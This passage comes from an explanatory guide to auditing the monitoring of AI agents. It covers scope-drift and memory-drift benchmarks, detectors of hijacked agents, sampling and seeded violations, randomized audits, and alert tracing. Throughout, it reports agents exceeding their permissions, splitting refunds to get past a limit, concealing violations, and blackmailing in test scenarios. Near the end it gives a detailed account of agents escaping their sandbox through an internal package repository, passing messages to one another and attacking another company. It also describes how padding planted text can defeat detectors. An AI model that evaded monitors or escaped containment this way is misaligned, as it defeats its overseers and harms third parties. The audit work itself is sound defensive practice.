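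Cao and colleagues selected tasks that elicit drift so, as they note, these rates do not estimate how often agents exceed their scope in ordinary use. During construction, two models each ran every task four times, and an automatic check passed the task only if at least two of the eight runs contained a violation. Otherwise another model revised the task, often to make the temptation stronger, and tasks that still failed went to a person for review. About 88% of the final tasks went through at least one revision. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the highest rate in the table, was one of the two models used in these trials, so the selection may have raised its rate.

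Most of the violations were avoidable, since at least one run completed 86% of the tasks without any. However, a person who checked 20 of the tasks found a flaw in the permitted route for six of them. The benchmark can also undercount violations, because the program recognises only those on its list.

Different types of violation occur at different points in a run. The most common type, access to unnecessary data, peaks between 20% and 50% of the way through. Agents tend to extend a task's scope or duration between 60% and 80%, and their use of tools outside the permitted set peaks after 70%. These figures cover all violating calls, not just the first in each run. For the refund agent, the auditor could therefore search for early lookups of other customers' orders, and for any calls after the agent has sent the customer its final email.

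In one task, a user asked for a poll to find a meeting time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the poll, but also sent calendar invitations and saved a summary, which the user had neither requested nor forbidden. Whether this counts as a violation depends on the approved baseline. The model did disclose both actions in its final message, and auditors can search such messages for work that nobody requested.

Other tools try to spot drift during a long session from its text alone. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) compares each user message with example sentences that describe good and bad working habits. Wang, who works for the company that makes the tool, reports that the scores reached an AUC of 0.83 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on real coding sessions labelled by another model. The method scores only the user's messages, so an auditor cannot use it to show that an agent's tool calls have changed.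 The results also depend on how the examples are worded. On an earlier test set, rewriting them from general maxims into descriptions of concrete actions raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.79.

### Drift caused by memory

Many agents store facts about their users and retrieve them in later tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant personal preferences change the arguments of tool calls. In one scenario, the agent remembers that the user skims novels, and then must merge a large product catalogue. The habit is irrelevant to the merge, but the agent may choose "quick" validation instead of "comprehensive".

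The benchmark has 105 such scenarios from seven professional fields. Dabas and colleagues ran each one with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that expressed a preference, such as impatience or thrift. They measured the share of critical arguments whose values were worse than in the run without memories. Across eight models, this share was 5–12% with neutral memories and 38–83% with memories that expressed a preference, so the presence of memories alone does not explain the effect.

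These are also worst cases, because a model wrote each scenario and revised it over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible. Some of the effect came from shared wording, for instance when a memory used a word that was also an option in the tool. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove such overlaps, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 41% for GPT-5.4.

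Real tools have the same weakness. A scanner flagged 608 of 6,062 public tools as susceptible, including one with a setting that makes private code public. Dabas and colleagues tried to induce drift in 50 flagged tools and 50 unflagged ones, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged. If these rates held for all the tools, about 840 would be susceptible, including about 330 that the scanner did not flag. The samples are small, but an auditor should not treat an unflagged tool as safe.

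The same comparison works in an audit. If the refund agent has a memory, the auditor replays a task on the test system with the stored memories and again without them. If the agent skips the policy search only when it has the memories, she restores them one at a time to find the one responsible. To do this, she needs a copy of the memory as it was on the day of the task.

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. Before live use, the system replays recorded tasks, rewriting one memory at a time to remove any suspicious instruction. It records whether the agent's next action changed, whether an attack or a policy violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded. It repeats each comparison three times and takes the majority result. A small model learns from these results to predict the four effects before the agent acts. In live use, this model scores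 every retrieved memory without any replays, and a second model rewrites those that score above a threshold.

Pan and colleagues tested DriftGuard on memories that attackers had planted. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless memories, DriftGuard found 55–73% of the harmful ones on three benchmarks. The best general-purpose model they tried found 40–56%. As a live defence, DriftGuard reduced the success rates of three types of attack from 20–77% to 3–6% and added about 1.5 seconds per task.

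DriftGuard's flags would still need checking. In 1,000 memories from the hardest benchmark, it would flag about 23 of the 41 harmful ones and 96 of the harmless ones, so roughly four flags in five would be false. It also examines memories one at a time, so it could miss several that cause harm only in combination. Because the tests used planted attacks, they do not show whether it would catch an ordinary preference like the one for skimming novels. An organisation that uses DriftGuard should log the original text of every memory it rewrites, since rewriting otherwise removes the evidence of what influenced the agent.

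### Auditing the drift record

The auditor first checks whether anyone reset the reference period in a way that hid a change. Suppose the retailer compares each month with the one before. Refunds on complaints rise by two percentage points a month for ten months, from 32% to 52% of calls, while lookups fall from 43% to 23%. The monthly index never exceeds 0.003, but between the first month and the last it is 0.22. She asks for every reference period the retailer has used, with the date, reason and approver of each change. She then recalculates the index against the oldest period that is still comparable. A new reference period after an approved model change is reasonable if the retailer measured and accepted the difference between the old behaviour and the new. She checks changes to the thresholds in the same way, especially increases made shortly after an alarm.

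She next lists all known changes to the model, prompt, tools and memory, using the provider's notices and the retailer's change history. For each date, the drift record should contain measurements from before and after the change, even if they don't differ. If the retailer replaced the model on 3 June and every chart stayed flat, the new model may behave like the old one, or the monitor may have stopped working or be reading stored results. To find out, she adds a known number of extra refunds to a copy of the log and checks whether the chart moves.

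A shift that matches no known change also needs an explanation. The first to rule out is a change in workload, and an undisclosed model update is also possible. The test by Chauvin and colleagues could help detect such an update. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway returned the probabilities the test requires.

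Finally, she recalculates the charts from the log, lists every date on which a value crossed its threshold, and looks for a case opened in response. If she finds five crossings but only three cases, the control failed for the other two, even if a faulty batch of coffee machines caused those crossings. She uses the alert records to check how staff handled the three cases.

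## Measuring what the monitoring misses

A short list of alerts proves little about an agent's conduct. If the retailer's monitor raised twelve correct alerts in four months, there may have been only twelve violations, or there may have been 1,200, of which the monitor flagged 1%. To find out which, the auditor has to estimate how many violations the monitor missed.

### Error rates and base rates

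Suppose the refund agent makes 1,000,000 tool calls in about four months, and 100 of them are violations. The monitor flags 90 of the violations and 1% of the compliant calls.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Compliant calls | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of real violations that the monitor flags, here 90 ÷ 100 = 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of compliant calls that it flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged calls that are real violations, here 90 ÷ 10,089 = 0.9%. More than 99% of the alerts are false because compliant calls outnumber violations by about 10,000 to one.

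The share of all calls that are violations is the base rate. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR ÷ (πR + (1 − π)F).

The retailer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.009% for half of the alerts to be genuine. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging such a monitor, because one that never flagged anything would classify about 99.99% of calls correctly, compared with about 99% for this one.

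Reading 10,089 alerts at five minutes each takes about 840 hours, or 50 hours a week. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) conclude in a theoretical paper, *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, that when human review capacity is short, the false-positive rate of an AI system that sorts cases matters as much as how intensively it looks for violations. An analyst clearing 600 alerts a week, nearly all of them false, may well dismiss the few real ones too.

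Real base rates vary widely with the setting and with what counts as a violation. A newsletter from Holistic AI (2026), a vendor, relays two examples. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real production systems, or about one in 47,000. The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about one in twelve. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 0.2% at the first rate and 89% at the second.

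By checking its alerts, the retailer can measure precision but not recall, because the ten missed violations are among the 989,911 calls that nobody has looked at.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

Any error rates a vendor quotes for its monitor depend heavily on the test data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of programs that look for hijacked or otherwise abnormal agents. An agent is hijacked when it follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a tool's result. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, depending on the evaluation, and no evaluation varied that share.

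Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on two collections of agent runs. The first is AgentDrift, a benchmark unconnected with the drift statistics in the paper *Agent Drift*. It contains 12,536 synthetic runs in five fields, including banking and email: 5,536 attacked runs, 4,000 ordinary harmless runs, 1,500 harmless runs that are harder to tell from attacks, and 1,500 failed attacks. The second collection consists of 2,294 runs in which an attack succeeded and 392 harmless runs, all taken from the AgentDojo benchmark, which Shavit also used.

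They trained several detectors on AgentDrift and set each one's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacked runs in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that needs no training on AgentDrift. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's calls, without the tools' results, and prompts it to judge whether the latest call serves a goal the user did not set. The table gives the results on AgentDrift runs not used in training, recalculated as if 2% of runs were attacked. The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks an attacked run above a harmless one.

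| What the detector uses | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as the number of calls | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Behaviour and order of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Full text of the run | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 15 |
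| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |

Despite an AUC of 0.879, the detector raises about twelve false alerts for every true one. Its precision also depends on the kind of harmless runs it checks. It flagged 11.8% of the ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of the difficult ones, so its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. An auditor therefore needs to know the base rate and the kind of harmless runs used to calculate a precision figure.

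Trained detectors can also fail when an agent gains new tools. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding more and more tool names from the detectors. With every name hidden, the detector that uses the order of tools went from the best of the three to the worst. Its AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, below the 0.830 of the simple behavioural detector, and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training largely fixed this and kept the false-positive rate between 5% and 7%. If the retailer gives its agent a gift-voucher tool, it should retest any detector trained on the original four tools.

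The detectors did even worse when the benchmark changed. None of those trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo runs, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Even the full-text detector failed, though it had been nearly perfect on AgentDrift and reached 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself. It had apparently learned how each benchmark was made. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training runs but only about 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the compromised runs and in none of the harmless ones.

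AlignmentCheck did carry over to AgentDojo, with AUCs of 0.930 and 0.934, perhaps because it checks whether an action serves the user's request. At a 2% attack rate, most of its alerts were still false. Its precision was 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude, though the Claude figure is uncertain (95% interval 20% to 59%).

An attacker could also fool some of the trained detectors by making the planted text longer. Adding 1,200 characters cut recall from 77.1% to 3.3% for the detector that uses behaviour and tool counts, and to zero for the detector that uses the order of tools. Abbasi and colleagues did not check whether the longer attacks would still hijack an agent.

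The study compares only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction. One benchmark is synthetic, and the other has few harmless runs. The detectors are mostly simple ones built for the study, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how a commercial product would perform. The results are still a strong reason for the retailer to test a vendor's product on its own agent and tools before accepting the vendor's recall figure.

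### Sampling the calls that nobody flagged

Auditors can look for missed violations directly by reading a random sample of unflagged calls. For each call, they read the whole task and the order's earlier refunds, because the second €130 payment for the coffee machine looks harmless on its own.

Suppose she reads 3,000 unflagged calls and finds no violation. If the true rate of violations among them were p, the chance of finding none in n random calls would be (1 − p)ⁿ. She looks for the highest p at which this chance is still 5%, which gives

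p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

For a clean sample of 3,000 calls, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 0.1% at 95% confidence. Across 989,911 calls, that would be about 990 missed violations, compared with the 90 that the monitor found. The monitor's recall could therefore be as low as 90 ÷ (90 + 990), or about 8%.

In the example, the monitor actually missed ten violations, and a random sample of 3,000 calls would include none of them about 97% of the time. To rule out ten or more missed violations, she would have to read about 256,000 calls without finding one. Random sampling works well for exposing a monitor that misses thousands of violations, but confirming that a monitor misses only a few takes a very large sample.

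The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every violation in the sample. If she recognises only 80%, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, or about 1,240 calls. She can estimate her error rate by having a second person read part of the sample without seeing her conclusions. She separately reports any calls she cannot classify.

She also has to say which calls the sample could have included. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes an audit protocol in which the auditor states which population each record behind an opinion came from, what was excluded and why. Someone else then regrades a sample of the records and works out the exclusions again from the stated population. If the retailer's export left out calls that timed out, the 0.1% limit does not apply to those calls.

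### Sampling by consequence

Rules that a program can check on every call need no sampling. The auditor should reserve human reading for rules that need judgement, and do most of it where a missed violation would do the most harm.

In a stratified sample, she divides the calls into groups, called strata, and decides how many to read in each. Here she allocates the same 3,000 readings by consequence.

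| Unflagged calls | Number | Calls read | Upper limit on missed violations if she finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds that bring an order above €200 or follow a refusal | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Other refunds | 148,111 | 700 | About 630 |
| Lookups, searches and emails | 840,000 | 500 | About 5,000 |

She can now give a firm answer about the refunds that matter most, provided she judged them correctly. This leaves her with a much weaker limit for lookups, searches and emails, which is acceptable only if programs have already checked for the worst things that could go wrong there, such as an email to the wrong person. She reports each group separately because the calls she cares about least would dominate a combined limit. She should also define the groups before reading anything, or she may be tempted to draw the boundaries to fit what she finds.

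If she finds violations, she uses the rate in each group's sample to estimate that group's total. Two violations among the 700 ordinary refunds sampled would suggest about 420 among all 148,111, though with only two cases, the 95% interval runs from about 50 to 1,500.

Every audit should include some random readings from each group, even if earlier audits found nothing there. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which someone uses past infractions to decide when and how intensively to monitor, and those decisions determine which infractions appear in the data next time. In the model, past data has no value if that person seeks only the best immediate result. A retailer that searched only for split refunds, because it had found some before, would keep finding them and learn nothing about vouchers.

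### Seeded violations

Sampling works poorly when violations are rare, but the auditor can add seeded violations. These are harmless, authorised test events that deliberately break a rule to check whether they are logged, flagged and followed up. Because she knows how many she planted, she can calculate the monitor's recall on them directly.

The event has to be safe even if every control fails. For the refund agent, she can create orders for invented customers whose payment cards belong to the retailer, so any refund goes back to the retailer. She should not use a real customer's order or data. She also agrees in advance how to stop the test, and checks that the seeded refunds will not reach the published accounts or trigger an automatic block on the payment account.

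She needs written authorisation from someone with authority over the systems that states the kinds of event, the dates and the largest sum involved. The payment provider may have to agree too. One manager outside the monitoring team keeps a sealed list of the events and steps in if an analyst is about to report a seeded event to the police, a regulator or a customer.

The reviewers should not know which events are seeded or when they will arrive. The retailer can tell the reviewers that tests take place during the year, which is fairer to them and barely weakens the test. Names, amounts and times should resemble real ones, because reviewers would easily recognise an order from "Test Customer" for exactly €201 as a test. The auditor also spreads the events over the year, including weekends and the days after software updates.

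Each event should enter through the agent's normal route, because a false entry written straight into the log would test the monitor but not the logging. The auditor can send the agent a prepared complaint or, if the agent won't commit the violation, have an engineer make the call from the agent's account. The violations should vary and include awkward ones, such as a refund for a product that works. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes another kind worth copying, in which an agent acts without permission and then asks for it as though the action were still pending. For the retailer, this would be a €260 refund followed a minute later by a request for approval.

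The auditor then follows each event through to the final decision on it. Suppose the log recorded all 60 events and the monitor flagged them all, but analysts correctly identified only 51 as violations. The monitor's recall on these events was 100%, while the monitor and analysts together identified 85%. Reporting only the monitor's recall would hide the 9 violations the analysts missed.

If the monitor catches all 60 events, its true recall on such events is probably above 95%, because a monitor with 95% recall would catch all 60 only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). If it misses one, the lower limit falls to about 92%. If the 60 events include ten of each of six kinds, however, catching all ten of one kind supports a recall above only about 74% for that kind.

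The result applies only to the kinds of violation seeded, and the auditor can seed only those she thinks of. If she plants split refunds and the agent has begun issuing vouchers in exchange for good reviews, a perfect score on the refunds doesn't show whether the monitoring would catch the vouchers. Random sampling gives weaker limits but can find violations that nobody thought of, so an audit needs both seeding and sampling. After the test, the retailer should remove the seeded events from its drift charts and violation counts.

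### Random audits when agents can conceal

Agents may change their behaviour because they expect someone to check it. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) model this mathematically. The working paper has not been peer reviewed.

The players are a provider and an agent. The provider writes the agent's training objective, including the penalties for misconduct, and commits to choosing at random how to evaluate the agent's work. The agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised action, it also decides how much to conceal, for instance by rewriting its command history or working through a part of the system with weaker logging.

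The starting point is an idea from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that people refrain from an offence if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Authorities can then inspect rarely if the penalty is large. In simplified form, let g be the agent's gain from a violation after the cost of concealing it, q the chance that an audit still finds evidence, and S the penalty. An audit probability a deters the violation if

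a × q × S ≥ g, or a ≥ g ÷ (qS).

If an agent gains 2 points in the training objective from a violation, an audit has a 50% chance of finding evidence, and the penalty is 400 points, auditing 1% of tasks is enough to offset the gain. If the worst penalty is losing the 10 points for the task, the provider has to audit 40%. If the agent can remove all the evidence and still come out with a gain, audits have no chance of finding any, so no audit rate or penalty works.

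Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in the model if evidence of the violation survives concealment, the agent cannot learn before acting whether it will be audited, and the provider can impose a penalty larger than the loss of the task's reward. If an agent can discover the audit plan with some effort, deterrence requires a minimum audit rate that a larger penalty cannot lower. Rare audits with severe penalties are then the most vulnerable to an agent that investigates first. Where an agent can easily erase the evidence, the provider has to keep better records, make concealment harder, or reduce what the agent gains from a violation.

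More auditing deters some violations but gives the agents that still commit them a stronger reason to hide them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider audits 10% of tasks, 1,000 tasks contain violations, and an audit of such a task finds evidence half the time. The provider detects 50 violations. It then doubles the audit rate to 20%. Violations fall to 800, but the remaining ones are better hidden, so an audit finds evidence only 20% of the time and the provider detects 32. A manager who saw only the 36% fall in detections would overestimate the improvement, because violations fell by only 20% and each remaining one is less likely to be detected (4% instead of 5%).

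Gans and Holden use the model to explain the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Many of OpenAI's agents already had the answers they needed, but they expected a check on how they had obtained them and kept attacking other systems to find out how to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and stopping earned nothing. The agents expected to be disqualified if caught, but disqualification could only take away the credit for the task, so an unauthorised attempt was never worse than giving up. Giving some credit for stopping would have changed that comparison. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, so in the model's terms the failures were that the penalty was too small and that the grader was fixed in advance, which gave the agents a reason to learn about it.

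This is a plausible after-the-fact reading of one incident. Gans and Holden have not tested the model in a working company, and its predictions depend on whether their assumptions about how trained agents weigh gains and penalties are correct.

### Whether the incentives fit trained models

Some experiments suggest that models respond to the prospect of an audit. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* reports tests of three frontier models in scenarios where earlier models had blackmailed people who were about to deactivate them. The system prompt stated an audit probability between 0% and 95%. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, and the models mentioned that probability more often in their reasoning.

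Costs can influence agents too. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes experiments by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung in which 20 commercial models each ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year, with instructions to maximise profit. Some invented company policies to avoid processing returns. When the simulation charged them for the text they generated while thinking, they weighed refund decisions less carefully. The agents responded to incentives, but not with perfect calculation, and Soltes calls them "myopic and biased". By contrast, the agent in Gans and Holden's model always knows the true odds of an audit.

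Models also respond differently to the same oversight. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had three models set prices in a simulated market with two sellers, under passive logging, a single request to revise the price, or a veto. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, while the request to revise moved DeepSeek-Chat V3 past it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three forms of oversight. A provider that used one audit rate for every model would probably deter some and not others.

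An employee can avoid a fine after only reading about it, but a model that learns from rewards in training is affected mainly by the penalties it receives there. In the example with 1% audits and a 50% chance of finding evidence, an agent that broke the rule in 1,000 training runs would receive the penalty about five times. Whether that is enough to change its behaviour depends on the training, which the formula does not cover. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty may not change how an agent ranks its actions, and that an agent may give up nothing by concealing a violation if it uses the provider's resources to do so. A penalty also cannot easily deter an agent that does not recognise a violation, such as one that sends calendar invitations because a tool's note recommends them.

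Better evidence supports the assumption that agents sometimes conceal what they have done. *The Agent Knew* cites Anthropic's finding that earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview hid unauthorised edits from the change history. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* reports that agents are substantially harder to catch when they know they are being monitored.

The retailer rents its model and does not write the training objective, so it cannot set the penalties that Gans and Holden describe, but it can keep evidence where the agent cannot alter it and make its checks hard to predict. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to those that alerts trigger, so that agents cannot learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. The auditor can choose her sample after the period has ended, when no agent can act on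 the choice. If alerts have fallen during the year, she compares the fall with her own count of violations from the payment provider's records, and seeds some violations concealed in ways that agents have used.

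## Tracing alerts to investigations

An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. In the seeded test, the monitor flagged all 60 violations, but analysts dismissed nine of them. To find out how staff treat real alerts, the auditor takes a sample and traces who handled each one, what they decided, what evidence they relied on and what happened next. She also starts from known incidents and looks for the alerts that came before them.

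The auditor needs to trace both forward from alerts and backward from known incidents, because a forward trace misses incidents that never raised an alert and a backward trace covers only incidents that somebody has already discovered.

### From an alert to its outcome

The auditor takes the list of alerts from the monitor, because the case system where analysts record their work contains only the alerts that reached it. Suppose the refund monitor raised 10,089 alerts in four months, but the case system contains 9,640. A suppression rule may have hidden the other 449, or the software may have merged them with other alerts or lost them. The auditor samples from the full list, so that these 449 are as likely to be selected as the rest, and adds every alert that the monitor rated severe.

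For each alert, she finds out who received it and whether that person opened it. She reads the disposition, then looks up the evidence it relies on instead of accepting the analyst's summary. Finally, she checks the outcome in the system where it should have taken effect. If an analyst wrote that the retailer had suspended the agent, the payment provider's list should contain no refunds issued by the agent after the suspension.

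| Document | What the auditor takes from it | Timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log and payment provider's list | The action behind the alert and the agent's next steps | First violating action, later ones |
| Monitor's output | Alert number, rule and version, original severity | Alert raised |
| Suppression rules with their history | Author, reason and expiry date of each rule | Rule created, changed, removed |
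| Paging and queue records | Who received the alert | Sent, acknowledged |
| Case record with its history | Disposition, reason, author, changes of severity, links to other cases | Opened, each change, closed |
| Access logs of the case and order systems | Which records the analyst looked at | Each record opened |
| Rota, list of powers, handover notes | Who was on duty, what they could stop, what they passed on | Start and end of shift, handover |
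| Agent settings and access keys | Whether the agent really stopped | Key disabled, key restored |

The auditor converts all times to one time zone before comparing them. If the agent log uses UTC and the case system uses local time, an analyst may appear to have closed an alert before the monitor raised it.

### Four response times

The timestamps show where a response lost time. Let t₀ be the first violating action, t₁ the alert, t₂ the moment a person first opens it, t₃ the decision, and t₄ the moment from which the agent can no longer commit the violation. Then

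- time to alert = t₁ − t₀
- time to human review = t₂ − t₁
- time to decision = t₃ − t₂
- time to containment = t₄ − t₃

Suppose the refund agent starts splitting refunds at 09:00 on a Monday and the monitor raises an alert at 11:00. An analyst opens it at 10:00 on Tuesday and decides at 10:30 to suspend refunds, and an engineer disables the agent's key at 12:30. The four intervals are 2 hours, 23 hours, 30 minutes and 2 hours, so the agent could split refunds for 27.5 hours. A faster monitor would cut at most 2 hours from that total, while an analyst on duty on Monday afternoon could cut most of the 23-hour wait.

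The average review time leaves out alerts that nobody opened. If analysts open 90 of 100 alerts within an hour and never open the other ten, the average is still under an hour. The auditor therefore reports the median and the slowest cases, and lists the unopened alerts separately with their age. She also checks when the organisation starts and stops measuring each time. A company that measures "response time" from the moment an analyst opens the alert leaves out the time the alert spent waiting to be opened.

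### An alert closed as "expected behaviour"

At 14:05 on 8 September, the refund tool refused the agent's €260 call for the coffee machine, and the monitor raised an alert. An analyst opened the alert at 09:40 the next day and closed it at 09:41 as "expected behaviour". She probably meant that the tool had correctly blocked the call, but the alert was about the agent's behaviour in making it.

"Expected" can also mean that something happens often or that the retailer permits it. An agent may request refunds above the limit every day without permission. To justify the closure, the analyst would have needed evidence for four assumptions.

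| Assumption | Evidence that would support it | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may request a refund above €200 before it has approval | A rule in the baseline of 8 September that lets a refused call start an approval request | No such rule |
| The agent accepted the refusal | Its next step on the order was a request for approval, or it attempted no further refund | Refunds of €130 at 14:06 and 14:07 |
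| The retailer paid nothing above the limit without approval | The provider's list for the order, compared with the supervisors' approvals | €260 paid, no approval |
| The analyst checked the order before closing the alert | An entry in the order system's access log | The analyst never opened the order |

The same closure could be correct with different records. Suppose the baseline contained such a rule, the agent requested approval at 14:06, a supervisor approved €260 at 14:40, and the agent made one payment at 14:41. If the analyst had linked those records to the case, one minute would have been enough for her review.

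Even an immediate review would probably not have saved the €260, since the agent made its last payment two minutes after the refusal. But if the agent split refunds on three more orders after 09:41 on 9 September, the retailer could have prevented those by investigating the first one instead of closing the alert.

### Ways that alerts go astray

The simplest failure is an alert that nobody opens. Some case systems close old alerts automatically, so a "closed" status doesn't prove that a person saw the alert. The auditor looks for a named person and an entry in the access log.

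Bulk closure leaves many closures with the same timestamp. If an analyst closed 240 alerts at 17:58 on a Friday and gave the same reason for each, the auditor asks what the alerts had in common. Closing them together is sensible if one faulty rule produced them all as false alerts, provided the analyst identified the fault and checked that it explains every alert. The auditor tests a sample of the alerts against that explanation.

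Staff can also lower an alert's severity without closing it. A change from "high" to "low" may move the alert from a pager to a weekly list. The auditor compares the monitor's original rating with the final one and reads the reason for each reduction. Reductions made shortly before a response deadline deserve closer attention, because they can make a late response count as on time.

Suppression rules stop alerts from reaching anyone, often for a good reason. For example, an analyst might suppress alerts on refusals, intending to do so for a week, while engineers repair a fault that makes the refund tool refuse valid calls. If the rule has no expiry date, it may still be hiding alerts on calls the tool was right to refuse a year later. The auditor reruns the monitor on stored records without the suppression rules and examines the additional alerts.

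Repeated alerts can each look harmless. Suppose the monitor flags 14 refused refunds in five weeks, and six analysts close them separately because the tool blocked every call. Together, the alerts show that the agent keeps attempting refunds above its limit, and checking what it did after each refusal would reveal that it split the refunds into smaller payments. The auditor groups alerts by agent, tool, version and order, then checks whether anyone at the retailer does the same.

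A reviewer may recognise a violation but lack the authority to stop the agent. If only the operations director can suspend refunds, a reviewer who spots a violation at 02:00 may be unable to stop them until morning. A written list of who can suspend the agent isn't enough evidence that they can do so in practice, so the auditor can ask the night shift to suspend a test copy and time how long it takes.

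### From an incident back to its alerts

For the backward trace, the auditor collects incidents from sources that don't depend on the monitor. At the retailer, these include customers' complaints, disputed card payments, write-offs, and the violations she found when she applied the rules herself. For each incident, she finds out when the first violation occurred and searches for earlier alerts about the same agent, tool, account or order. She also searches staff messages and alerts that other teams handle, such as those about outages, because somebody may have noticed a problem without reporting it as an incident.

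If the auditor finds no alert before an incident, the monitor has a gap. If she finds one, she traces it forwards like any other alert. But almost any record can look like a warning to someone who knows what happened next, so she also counts similar alerts that no incident followed. Suppose three alerts on refused refunds came before a loss of €5,000. If the monitor raised 400 such alerts that year and the rest were harmless, each of the three was a weak warning. If it raised only five, the analysts had good reason to investigate further.

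### The warnings at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much a backward trace can uncover. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems while working on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software weaknesses. Their environments were supposed to isolate them from the internet, but they could install software packages through Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI hosted internally. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes warnings that go back to May.

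Agents began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory on 12 May, during training runs. By 26 May they had also used it to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and saw agents on the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, whom the team told or whether anyone opened a case.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about port sweeps, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweeps to the evaluation and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, and "advised"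 leaves open who made the decision.

The agents remained so active that Artifactory went down late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, according to OpenAI's timeline. They then took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online at 01:16 on 6 July. Over those two days, OpenAI removed the login that agents had shared, blocked the weakness they had used, and restricted the requests they could make.

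The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or recognise the significance of the agents' communication. Responders had found the board eight days before the July alert, and the internal team had seen it in use about 40 days before. A handover should have given both facts to the people about to decide whether it was safe to restart.

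OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The first runs in the data that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, and by 16:01 that day they were using a new message board. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the rebuild had erased all the old messages, so the agents had to set up the new board from scratch.

OpenAI reports no further alert until 12:03 on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. That alert flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory, which turned out to come from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Hugging Face had disclosed its breach on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. Responders connected the two incidents on 20 July, after they found Hugging Face credentials among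 files that the agents had stored with an outside service. After a breach at another firm, a company that runs agents could search its agents' records for that firm's name to check whether they were involved.

### An investigation that did not stop the run

The 27 June alert would pass much of a forward trace. The tool detected real misconduct, and the alert reached people who could investigate it. They identified the right evaluation and two of the main things its agents were doing wrong, then reached a decision. An auditor who checked only whether each alert had an owner and a disposition might mark the control as effective, even though the agents kept their access.

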